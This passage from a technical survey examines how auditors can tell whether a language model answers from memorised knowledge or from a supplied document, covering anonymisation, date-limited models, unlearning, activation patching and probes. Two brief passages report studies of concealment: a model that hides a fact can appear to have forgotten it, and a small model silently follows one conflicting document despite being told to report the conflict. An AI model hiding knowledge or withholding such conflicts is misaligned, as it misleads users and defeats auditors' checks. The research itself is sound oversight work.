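Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. For questions from the last quarter of 2024, the outcomes came after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23, so general ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions.

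This only partly answers the objection. The models differ in more than their cutoffs, since only GPT-5.1 is reasoning-trained. Li and colleagues don't say how many questions the comparison used, and they date DeepSeek's cutoff to December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. DeepSeek's training data may also have covered more of the events leading up to each outcome without including the outcome. But each model's scores got sharply worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. If the questions had become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

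### When instructions work better

Telling a model to ignore a fact works better when the question is directly about that fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with pretend cutoffs on three kinds of question. Models gave the answer suited to the earlier date for 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who was president, and 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed. The rate was 19.2% when the fact to be ignored affected the answer only indirectly. For example, with a pretend cutoff of 2018, the right year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, but models often gave 2021, when the games took place after the pandemic delayed them.

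On these indirect questions, two reasoning models succeeded 48–72% of the time, compared with 13–20% for two ordinary models. This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' because the two studies measure different things. In this study, a model succeeds if it switches to the other of two answers, so a reasoning model can work out which answer someone in 2018 would have given, even if it still remembers the real one. In Li and colleagues' test, the model has to produce a realistic level of uncertainty, which is much harder to fake.

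The auditor's question is closer to the indirect kind, because the bankruptcy affects the answer without appearing in the question. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found an extreme failure on a similar task. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only a few of these.

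Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that the output of an instructed model can't reveal what θ(t) would have produced. A good forecast could come from skill or memory, and a bad one could come from real ignorance or an imitation of it. The proof assumes nothing about how models behave, so the output can still be useful evidence. A drop from 98% to 40%, for example, is much easier to explain by memory than by a sudden loss of skill. But the proof means that the auditor needs some comparison from outside the instructed run.

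### Disguising the company

The auditor can try to stop the model from recognizing the company instead of asking it to ignore the bankruptcy. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) tested this approach early on by replacing company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, the disguised headlines produced better forecasts than the originals, even for dates within the training data. The model's general impressions of a company apparently hurt its forecasts more than any memory of the outcome helped them.

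Long documents are much harder to disguise than headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening remarks of earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. GPT-4o correctly matched one masked text to the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The text still mentioned design centers, a retail network and a large order that had held up production. GPT-4o also identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Smaller companies should be harder to recognize, but a model's failure to name a company doesn't prove that it has no useful memory of that company. The model may still recognize the industry and the year, and have learned that many such companies failed.

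Stronger anonymization also removes useful evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. The layoffs are a sign of trouble at a struggling retailer but may be good cost control at a profitable technology company. Masking the name and the number makes the two announcements look the same.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a task similar to the filing example. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls and asked for the probability that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. They disguised the transcripts in two ways. Simple masking replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders. The stronger method used a language model to mask the text, tested whether the model could still identify the company or date, and paraphrased the text if it could, for up to three rounds.

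| | Original text | Simple masking | Masking and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company names that the model could identify | not tested | 66.88% | 9.04% |
| Dates that the model could identify | not tested | 6.03% | 2.81% |
| Rise in the downgrade rate per standard deviation of the model's score | 6.1 points | 4.7 points | 4.9 points |

The last row uses only calls from after the model's training cutoff, so remembered outcomes can't explain why the original text did better. The disguises had removed real information about credit risk. Wu and colleagues asked for supporting quotes and found that about 59% of the loss came from passages the model still cited but now judged differently, and the rest came from evidence it no longer cited.

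A difference between the named and the disguised filing is therefore not a clean measure of memory. Documents from after the cutoff make it possible to subtract the lost information:

difference before the cutoff = memory + lost information

difference after the cutoff = lost information

memory = difference before the cutoff − difference after the cutoff

This assumes that the disguise removes the same amount of information in both periods. For simple masking, Wu and colleagues' estimates imply a difference of 1.8 points before the cutoff and 1.4 after. The 0.4 points left for memory are far smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Memory therefore seems to have mattered little for this task, though GPT-4o-mini is a small model and a downgrade gets much less press coverage than a bankruptcy.

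For the filing, the auditor could proceed like this:

1. Replace the names of the company, its managers, products, customers and lenders, using the same placeholder each time a name appears.
2. Shift the dates together so that the order of events stays the same, and round figures that would identify the company. The debt ratio should stay, because the answer may depend on it.
3. Ask the model several times which company and year the filing describes. If it can tell, the disguise has failed.
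4. Ask the original question about the named and the disguised filing.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on filings from after the model's cutoff to see how often the disguise alone changes an answer.

Placeholders also make a document look odd. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) instead swaps names between documents, which keeps the text natural. The risk for an auditor is that a real company's name could lead the model to use what it remembers about that company.

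### Models trained on older text

A model whose training data end before the bankruptcy cannot have learned about it in training, so the auditor can leave the filing intact. Finding an otherwise comparable model is difficult. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a series of date-limited models, including one trained only on text up to 1999, and suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size, such as Llama-3.2-3B. But the ordinary models were better trained, so a difference in answers could come from ability instead of memory.

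The gap in ability has since narrowed for small models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of dated text. They come close to Google's Gemma-3-4B on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. The yearly versions of these models are public, so the auditor could give the same filing to a version from just before the bankruptcy and one from a few years later.

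*DatedGPT* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for forecasts of stock returns. When the training data extended past the forecast dates, the average return of portfolios based on the forecasts rose from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for one model with 4 billion parameters, and from 28.3 to 33.0 for DatedGPT itself. Later text therefore inflated these results, but most of the return remained without it. A third model family, ChronoGPT, showed no such increase, though its forecasts were generally weak.

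Of these methods, this one comes closest to comparing θ(all) with θ(t), but it shows how later knowledge affects a small research model. A larger commercial model has probably memorized more and may also read the filing better, so the auditor can't apply the result to it directly.

The other way to ensure that a model doesn't know the answer is to keep the model and ask about events that haven't happened yet. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their forecasting system every night for a week on open prediction markets. On the 64 markets that closed soon afterwards, it scored 0.1002 with access to news searches and 0.3609 without (lower is better), which is worse than always saying 50%. This context ablation gives a clean result because the model could not have remembered the outcomes when it lacked the news. On an older benchmark of past questions, removing search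 only raised the score from 0.1140 to 0.1230. Memory could explain some of the difference between the two results, but so could the different questions.

Questions about past events have a further problem when a system can search, because the search results can put the outcome into the context. A search for Google's share price, limited to articles from before July 2024, may still return a page that someone updated later. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the intended date, though leaving out every suspicious result changed their score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

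### Models trained without names

Researchers can also prevent a model from learning facts about particular companies and people. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names throughout the training text with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stayed the same within a document but changed between documents, so the model could follow a story without learning anything lasting about the person. They kept numbers and dates. For each such model, they also trained an ordinary one with the same design on the original text.

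These are the average scores for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Share of names replaced in training | Factual questions without context | Factual questions with context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| 50% | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| All that the software found | 2.9 | 48.1 |

Recall fell almost to zero even though the software missed 10–13% of names. The models also got better at using documents. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the score on one set of search-engine questions rose from 35.7 to 44.9.

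The drawbacks are harder to judge because all the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the nameless version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.8. The matching model trained with names scored 64.4 and Meta's original scored 68.5, so the gap with Meta's model probably comes from less training rather than the missing names. The nameless models were worse at predicting text and declined to answer more often. They also depend on good documents, since they have almost no knowledge of their own to use instead. Nobody knows whether the method would work in a model as large as the leading ones.

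Developers can't easily apply it to an existing model either. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on nameless text, its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. The auditor would need a matched pair of models trained from scratch. Comparing the two on the filing would show the effect of everything the ordinary model knows about named companies, including harmless background such as which lenders are banks, not just the effect of knowing about the bankruptcy.

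### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove selected knowledge from a trained model. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), the result should ideally be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. That would give the auditor θ(t) without full retraining.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, approximate this without changing the large model at all. They train one small model on text that includes the knowledge to forget and another on text without it, then use the difference to correct the large model's probabilities for each next token:

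corrected probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

P is the large model's probability, p is the probability from the small model with the unwanted knowledge, q is the probability from the small model without it, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "no" a probability of 0.90. The small model trained on text about the bankruptcy gives it 0.80, and the small model without that training gives it 0.50. With α = 1, the corrected probability of "no" is about 0.69.

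Merchant and Levy tested this on company mergers that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had memorized. With the correction, the model named the remembered targets much less often and scored almost as well on a general knowledge test. But the method is sensitive to format. If the large model is about to write a company's name where the small models would write a ticker symbol, the correction can be useless or produce strange output. The test also measured only whether the model named the merger, not whether the merger still influenced a judgment about something else.

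Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection to any unlearning tested only by the model's outputs, because a model that has learned to hide a fact can give the same answers as one that has forgotten it. In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues add that current evaluations can't show that information is gone from external stores or that it stays gone after later updates. An auditor who makes a model unlearn the bankruptcy should therefore also turn off its search tools and saved notes.

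### A rate instead of a verdict

The most reliable versions provide little information about any one answer. Li and colleagues' remaining gap is about 0.07 on average. If a forecast made without knowing the outcome scores 0.24 and a fully remembered one scores 0, that gap could mean that 29% of the answers were fully remembered, or that memory helped a little with all of them. The average is the same in both cases, and it doesn't identify the affected answers.

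The disguised filing gives stronger evidence because the model and the case stay the same. Suppose the model says "no" in 95% of runs with the named filing and 50% with the disguised one. If the same disguise rarely shifts answers by more than 10 points on filings from after the model's training cutoff, memory probably explains the difference. If it often shifts them by 40 points, the auditor has learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on memory of this company.

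An auditor who can't disguise a case well can still test whether the model recalls the outcome. The recall test by Gao and colleagues requires no retraining. It uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, and it scores each company and date separately. A high score shows that the model could have used the outcome, and a measured leakage rate for similar cases suggests how likely the model was to use it.

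## Comparing internal activity across the two runs

The tests so far rely on what the model writes or on the probabilities of its answers. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also compare its activations across the two runs, which is the fourth step of the two-run test. This could help distinguish overdetermination from a fallback without editing the filing. Memory contributes to the full run only under overdetermination, so the model's internal activity during that run should differ between the two cases.

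### Subtracting one run from the other

The two runs have to process the same words, or their activations will differ just because the words do. The auditor therefore takes the answer from the full run and feeds that text to the model in both runs, instead of letting the closed-book run write its own. The comparison then goes like this:

1. Match the tokens of the question and answer across the two runs. If the filing comes first, the question might start at token 40,001 in the full run and token 1 in the closed-book run, so the auditor counts from the start of the question.
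2. Record the residual stream at each layer for each matched token.
3. Subtract one vector from the other:

difference at layer l and token t = h(full run, l, t) − h(closed-book run, l, t)

Here h is the residual stream, and a longer difference vector means the filing changed the activations more. Even with matched tokens, the two runs are not fully comparable, because activations also depend on position and the prompt without the filing is much shorter. Replacing the filing with unrelated text of the same length, one of the controls described earlier, mostly solves this. To average over many prompts, *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) sorts the tokens into 11 groups, such as the question and the last token of the subject's name, and averages within each group.

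If the answer fed into both runs includes reasoning that quotes the debt ratio, the closed-book run contains the debt ratio too. Even without reasoning, the later words of an answer are easy to predict from the earlier ones. So the most useful place to compare the runs is usually the last token before the model answers "yes" or "no".

### Activation patching

Thousands of words about a company will change the activations whether or not they affect the answer. To find out which differences in the activations affect the answer, researchers use activation patching. They copy some activations from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes.

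Farahani and Johansson define the effects like this, where Y is the outcome, X is the version of the input (0 or 1), and M is the part of the model being tested:

total effect = Y(X = 1) − Y(X = 0)

indirect effect = Y(X = 0, with M copied from the run with X = 1) − Y(X = 0)

Suppose X = 0 is the original filing, X = 1 is the edited filing that describes a healthy company, and Y is the log-odds of "yes". If Y is −4 with the original and 2 with the edit, the total effect is 6. The auditor then reruns the original filing but copies in one layer's activations from the edited run. If Y rises to −1, the indirect effect through that layer is 3, half of the total effect. Editing the filing works better here than removing it, because the two runs then have almost the same length and their tokens line up.

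Farahani and Johansson applied this to ATLAS, an older system that combines a language model with document search. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without a document, so its memory was always enough to answer them. They then replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one. Overall, the model relied more on the document than on its memory.

Their method also detected a separate step in which the model evaluates a document's relevance. In one example, when asked for the capital of Sweden and given the sentence "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", the model answered Milan with a probability of 0.98. Without the words "in Sweden", it answered Stockholm. The sentence doesn't call Milan a capital, but the mention of Sweden was apparently enough for the model to treat the sentence as relevant and copy from it.

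### The two routes

Attention heads are small components of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen there.

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, compared the two runs head by head. In the full runs, the documents contained a false answer, so the researchers knew that a model giving this answer had taken it from the document. In the closed-book runs, they used only questions that the model answered correctly. They traced each answer backwards through the network to estimate how much every head contributed to it, then calculated:

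head score = average contribution to the document's answer − average contribution to the remembered answer in the closed-book run

They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring heads "parametric heads". Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Disabling 20 heads of the relevant type reduced the share of correct answers by 14–64%, depending on the dataset and setting, while disabling random heads had almost no effect.

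Some of the in-context heads copy text from the document, but others process the question. Disabling the in-context heads therefore also worsened closed-book answers, where there was no document. So activity in these heads doesn't by itself show that the model used the filing.

In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) measured how much the recall route still matters once a model has a document. They used causal tracing, a form of patching in which researchers corrupt part of the prompt, restore the original activations one at a time, and measure how far the right answer recovers:

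indirect effect = P(answer, corrupted run with one activation restored) − P(answer, corrupted run)

Restoring the last token of the subject's name had a large effect when the prompt had no document, which fits earlier evidence that models recall facts about a subject at that token. The researchers then added a short passage written by GPT-4 to each of 1,209 factual prompts. The effect fell about tenfold in LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and about 35-fold in Phi-2 (2.7 billion).

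They also blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject. This lowered the probability of the answer by 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2 when the prompt had no passage, but by less than 5% when it had one.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models relied very little on memory when they had a passage. That may be true, but overdetermination would produce much the same results. If the passage gives the answer, corrupting the subject's name may barely lower the answer's probability, which leaves little for the restored activation to recover. Blocking one route to the answer also changes little if the other is sufficient. Their third measurement showed a smaller change for LLaMA-2, with the subject's contribution to the last token through attention falling by a factor of only 1.6, so more than half remained.

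### Both signals in one run

The experiments by Kahardipraja and colleagues are better evidence that both routes can be active at once. When they gave models a document with a false answer and disabled the in-context heads, the models gave the remembered answer much more often. This could just mean that the models fall back on memory when they can't use the document, since disabling those heads is like removing it. But when they disabled the parametric heads instead, the models gave the document's answer slightly more often. If memory had been inactive while the document was present, disabling those heads should have changed nothing.

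Other experiments show the document suppressing memory. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave vision-language models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered for 2% of the buildings when the question named them and for 83% when the question used pictures.

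The researchers then looked for the cause in three models with 7–12 billion parameters:

- When they stopped the tokens of a written name from attending to the false statement, the remembered answer became much more likely.
- When they did this but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, most of that increase disappeared. The statement had evidently been suppressing recall in the feed-forward layers.
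- For pictures, blocking attention made little difference, so there had been little suppression to undo.
- When they copied the picture's activations from a late layer into the first layer, the remembered answers fell towards the rate for written names. This suggests that the models normally recognise a picture too late for the suppression to work.

These models behave much like the fallback model when a building is named in text, but they often answer from memory when it is pictured. The auditor's filing names the company in text, which makes a fallback more plausible. However, the statements in this experiment contradicted the models' memory, whereas the filing agrees with it. A model that suppresses its memory when it notices a conflict might not do so when there is none. The pattern also varies between models. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap between names and pictures, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B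 still gave the remembered country for 35% of named buildings and 56% of pictured ones.

### A direction that shifts the balance

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single place in the model that controls whether it answers from the context or from its stored knowledge. They gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and added an instruction to follow the statement or ignore it. After training on this task, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B correctly answered both versions of a question 85–95% of the time.

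Since the two prompts differed only in the instruction, the researchers could patch activations from one run into the other without changing the question or the statement. In Llama, copying the attention outputs of layers 12–16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer. The document's answer became likely only after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and the later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

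They then searched layer 16 for one direction u, a vector of length 1, such that swapping only this component between the two runs would swap the answers. Once they had it, they could remove the instruction and set the component by hand:

new h = h − (u · h)u + c × u

The first two terms remove the existing component along u, and the last adds a chosen amount, with c = 6 for the document and c = −6 for memory. With this change to one direction in one layer, the trained Llama model got both versions right 83% of the time, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-following version of Llama, which scored 73% without having trained on the task. It failed completely in the base model unless the prompt included examples.

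The auditor could calculate u · h for the filing and compare it with values from runs that followed the document and runs that followed memory, but the experiments don't show that this would correctly identify the source of the answer. The researchers found the direction using explicit instructions and answers that contradicted each other. If the filing and the memory both support "no", there is no such conflict, and a value on the document side would not rule out a contribution from memory. Steering also worked best when the model could copy its answer straight from the text, and a judgment about a company's finances usually isn't written in its filing.

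### Scores for context and memory

Several detectors use these findings to identify hallucinations, which here means statements that the documents contradict or don't support. For each token, they compute one score for the use of context and one for the use of memory, then subtract the context score from the memory score.

ReDeEP, from 2025, was the model for the later ones. According to Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, its context score looks at which parts of the document certain attention heads focus on:

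context score = cosine similarity between the new token and the document tokens that the chosen heads attend to most

Its memory score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's provisional prediction:

memory score = JSD(q before the layer, q after the layer)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from earlier, and q is the set of word probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that point. A large change suggests the layer has supplied a stored fact, though feed-forward layers also have other functions.

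Yeh and colleagues built LUMINA to avoid having to choose particular heads and layers. It runs the same answer twice, once with the real documents and once with documents from an unrelated question. If P and Q are the next-word probabilities in the two runs, the context score is:

context score = Σ P(a)P(b)k(a,b) + Σ Q(a)Q(b)k(a,b) − 2 Σ P(a)Q(b)k(a,b)

The sums cover all pairs of words a and b, and k measures how similar two words are, from 0 to 1, using the model's own word vectors. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this score stays low when the model only swaps a word for a near-synonym, which helps with long answers. It could be less suitable for the filing, because "yes" and "no" appear in similar places in text. Their vectors may therefore be similar, and the score could then understate a complete reversal of the answer.

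LUMINA's memory score measures how late the model settles on its next word:

memory score = Σ l × (1 − min(p(l) ÷ p(final), 1)) ÷ Σ (l ÷ H(l))

Here l is the layer number, p(l) is the probability that layer l would give to the word the model finally ranks highest, and H(l) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of that layer's prediction. Both sums leave out the last layer. The idea is that a model still changing its prediction in late layers is adding knowledge of its own, but it could also just be working on a harder question.

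Yeh and colleagues point out that ReDeEP's tests linked its scores to hallucination but not to the actual use of either source. They checked their own scores against four predictions. For example, the context score should be higher with documents than without them, and the memory score should be higher without them. All four predictions held in each of the four models. But these are differences between averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so they don't show that the scores can identify the source of a single answer.

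### Reading context use from a single run

DarkLens needs no second run. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (October 2026), start from the matrix that turns the residual stream into word probabilities. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect any word's probability, and researchers call these the dark space. The context score is the share of the vector's length that lies there:

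Dark Matter Ratio = length of the part of h in the dark space ÷ length of h

DarkLens then subtracts this ratio from ReDeEP's memory score, with a weight for each.

Directions with almost no effect on the next word can still reveal something about the document. The researchers tested this by shuffling these "dark" parts of the activations between tokens in layers 20–23. On one dataset, the shuffling reduced how often Qwen3-8B preferred the document's answer over its own from 88% of cases to 22%, but hardly changed its accuracy on factual questions without documents. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do the same general damage, lowered the preference only to 81%. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%.

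The same experiment shows why a low ratio is not evidence of memory. Disrupting the dark space made the remembered answer more likely, but it also made a plausible wrong answer found in neither source more likely by almost the same amount. The disruption seemed to reduce the model's use of the document without specifically increasing its use of memory.

These are the detectors' results, as the range over the models tested. Each figure is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance:

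| Benchmark | Models | ReDeEP | LUMINA | DarkLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all tasks | four, 7–13 billion parameters | 0.73–0.81 | 0.74–0.86 | not tested |
| HalluRAG, questions on Wikipedia | three, 7–13 billion | 0.68–0.79 | 0.92–0.99 | not tested |
| MS MARCO, long answers | three, 7–13 billion | 0.63–0.72 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.71–0.77 |
| CNN/DM, news summaries | three, 7–13 billion | 0.57–0.63 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.58–0.66 |
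| XSum, one-sentence summaries | six, 4–13 billion | 0.60–0.69 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.65–0.71 |

The first two rows come from Yeh and colleagues and the rest from Kuleshova and colleagues, so each team's detector did best in that team's tests. The reported precision and recall imply that LUMINA's excellent scores on HalluRAG come from only 79 test answers per model, of which 10–20 were hallucinated. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty also scored about 0.91 and 0.92 on two of the three models. Kuleshova and colleagues tuned DarkLens and ReDeEP on labelled examples but ran LUMINA with fixed settings, which may partly explain LUMINA's lower scores in their tests.

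MS MARCO and CNN/DM are both parts of RAGTruth, yet LUMINA scored lower on each part than on the whole for all three models. A detector can do well on a mixture of tasks partly by recognising which task has more hallucinations. Yeh and colleagues found a related problem in LUMINA's errors. Summaries tended to get low hallucination scores even when they contained a false statement, because most of the summary came from the document. Averaging over the response hid the false statement, much as whole-sentence comparisons did in the tests by Abbas and colleagues.

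### What the second run adds

Dropping the second run saves time, but not much in absolute terms. LUMINA, which runs the model twice, took less than a second per response on one graphics processor and was still faster than ReDeEP. A single run may still be worth it for a product that has to check every answer while writing it.

The loss is more serious for the auditor. The second run shows what the model would have predicted for this question without this filing. The Dark Matter Ratio lacks that comparison, so the auditor has to use other questions to judge whether a ratio of, for example, 0.3 is high or low. The ratio also doesn't show whether the model could have answered from memory. If the filing and the memory are each enough to produce "no", the model may process the filing thoroughly and get a high ratio, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect the memory.

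In LUMINA's second run, which omits the filing, the model would probably still give "no" a high probability. But LUMINA feeds the original answer into both runs instead of having the model generate a new one, so the auditor should also do an ordinary closed-book run. Neither method can show whether an available memory contributed to the answer.

A more fundamental problem with using these detectors to find hidden reliance is that the benchmarks label an answer as hallucinated when the documents don't support it. The filing supports "no", so the answer is fine by that standard, even if the model took it entirely from memory. Tuning ReDeEP or DarkLens on such labels could even make them worse at finding hidden reliance, because the tuning favors low scores for supported answers, wherever they came from.

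### A model that silently picks a side

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied disclosure directly, but with conflicts between two documents instead of between a document and the model's memory. For example, one document might say that the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 and the other that it came out in 1989. Their main model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is tiny by current standards. Even when told to point out any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In most of the others, it gave one document's answer without mentioning the conflict.

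To find where the model makes this choice, they averaged the activations over answers that followed each document and subtracted:

v = (average for document 2 − average for document 1), scaled to length 1

On new questions, the position along v at layer 13 separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. This still worked when the researchers swapped the order of the documents. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of v as it answered:

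new h = h + δ × RMS(h) × v

RMS(h) is the typical size of the numbers in h, so δ sets the strength of the steering relative to the existing activations. Without steering, the model chose document 2 in 51.5% of 200 cases. With δ = 3, this rose to 74.7% of the cases where it chose one of the documents, and with δ = −3 it fell to 32.2%. A random direction had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B, steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 attempts, compared with 2 for a random direction, so the effect seems real but small.

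The near-perfect score is of limited use to the auditor because it comes from the tokens where the model is already writing its answer, and in this experiment the answer alone shows which document the model followed. The auditor needs a measurement that works when both sources give the same answer, which this experiment did not test.

The best predictor of whether the model would mention the conflict was its activity at a different place, layer 17 just before the response began, and this prediction was weaker, with a score of 0.77. Assefa and Cho tested steering on 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction to report the conflict and could not answer correctly without the documents. Steering along the disclosure direction made it mention the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, which discouraged it from settling on one answer, raised this to 46. So choosing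 a source and reporting the choice appear to be partly separate processes, at least in this model, and a clear internal signal of the choice doesn't mean that the model will disclose it.

Nobody has shown that these findings carry over to the auditor's case. Apart from some of the behavioural tests on pictures, almost all the experiments used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the experiments on the two routes asked for a short fact, such as a capital or a date. A judgment about whether a company will repay its loans depends on many facts at once, and a larger model may combine them differently. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely give outsiders access to activations. An auditor who does have access should first test any score on answers whose source is known, for example from counterfactual edits, and include cases where the document and the memory agree.

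## Probes trained on paired runs, and what they detect

An auditor with thousands of answers to check may not want to run the model twice for each one. Instead, the auditor can run the model twice on a limited set of questions and use the results to train a probe. Every later answer then needs only the full run:

1. Run the model on many questions, each with and without its document.
2. Label each full run by comparing the two answers, for example "memory" if the answer stayed the same and "context" if it changed.
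3. Train the probe to predict these labels from the activations of the full runs.
4. Score new answers from the activations of their full runs alone.

Most such probes are logistic regressions:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the vector of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. The score is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. Training picks the w and b that best match the labels, so the probe will use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to where the answers came from.

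### Forcing the model to recall or read

Brink, Boer and Ulmer replaced the second step with examples in which only one source has the answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o-mini selects up to three names from each passage, and three tests check whether the model being tested can produce each name without reading it. The tests are a dialogue in which one speaker describes someone and another names them, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name. If the model succeeds at any of them, the name counts as known.

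- If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
- If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o-mini removes a different one, so the model has to read it.

The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", which the model completes. This produced 24,000–27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

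The researchers scored their probes with macro-F1. F1 combines how many examples of a class the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class, and macro-F1 averages this over the two classes. A perfect probe scores 1. These are the ranges over the three models:

| Input to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Text of the passage, without activations | 0.65–0.68 |
| Last layer, at the first word of the answer | 0.84 |
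| All layers, at the first word of the answer | 0.91–0.92 |
| All layers, at the end of the name | 0.94–0.96 |

A small neural network did slightly better than the linear probe, scoring up to 0.96. The text-only classifiers also did better than chance, because well-known and obscure names appear in different kinds of passages. For example, "towns" was more common around names the model had to read, and "countries" around names it could recall. But the probes did much better than the text-only classifiers, so they were clearly using something beyond these words.

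Without further training, the probes also reached accuracies from 92% to almost 100% on two other datasets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that only checked for a passage would have scored 100%. Every SQuAD question came with a passage that contained the answer, and no WebQuestions question came with a passage.

### When both sources have the answer

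The auditor's filing and the model's memory both support "no", but AttriWiki's training examples never have two usable sources. Brink and colleagues tested the linear probe on such cases separately, along with known facts paired with unrelated passages:

| Test | Is the answer in the passage? | Probe's usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | yes | context |
| WebQuestions | no passage | memory |
| Known fact with an unrelated passage | no | memory (92%) |
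| Known fact with a relevant passage | yes | context (87.1%) |

The third row shows that the probe doesn't just detect whether a passage is present, and the fourth shows that it doesn't just detect whether the model knows the fact. The researchers conclude from the fourth row that models mostly read the answer from the passage even when they could recall it. They may be right, since a similar model in the edited-passage test by Abbas and colleagues also followed the passage for about 87% of the claims it could recall. But the tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, and there is no independent check on the probe's classifications in the fourth row.

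All four rows could also be explained more simply if the probe detects whether the answer's words have already appeared in the prompt. They had appeared in every "context" example in training and in no "memory" example. To test this, the researchers placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.7% on ordinary SQuAD questions to 72.4%, and the neural network's fell from 97.2% to 54.1%. So the neural network seems to have relied heavily on repeated words, and the linear probe to a lesser extent. However, some classifications counted as errors may be correct, since the model could have copied the planted answer.

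The probe's output predicts mistakes. When the model needed its memory but the probe indicated that it had used an irrelevant passage, the risk of a wrong answer rose by up to about 70%. When the model needed the passage but the probe indicated that it had used its memory, the risk rose by only about 30%. This suggests that the probe measures something about how the model produced its answer, but copying a wrong name from a passage would also produce this pattern.

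The filing is a harder case because the answer "no" is a judgment rather than a name the model can copy. Brink and colleagues report that their method works less well when the answer doesn't contain a clear name. If the probe mostly detects copying, it might score every judgment as "memory", including those that rest entirely on the filing. The auditor would also need to train a new probe for each model.

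### Labels from answers with and without an image

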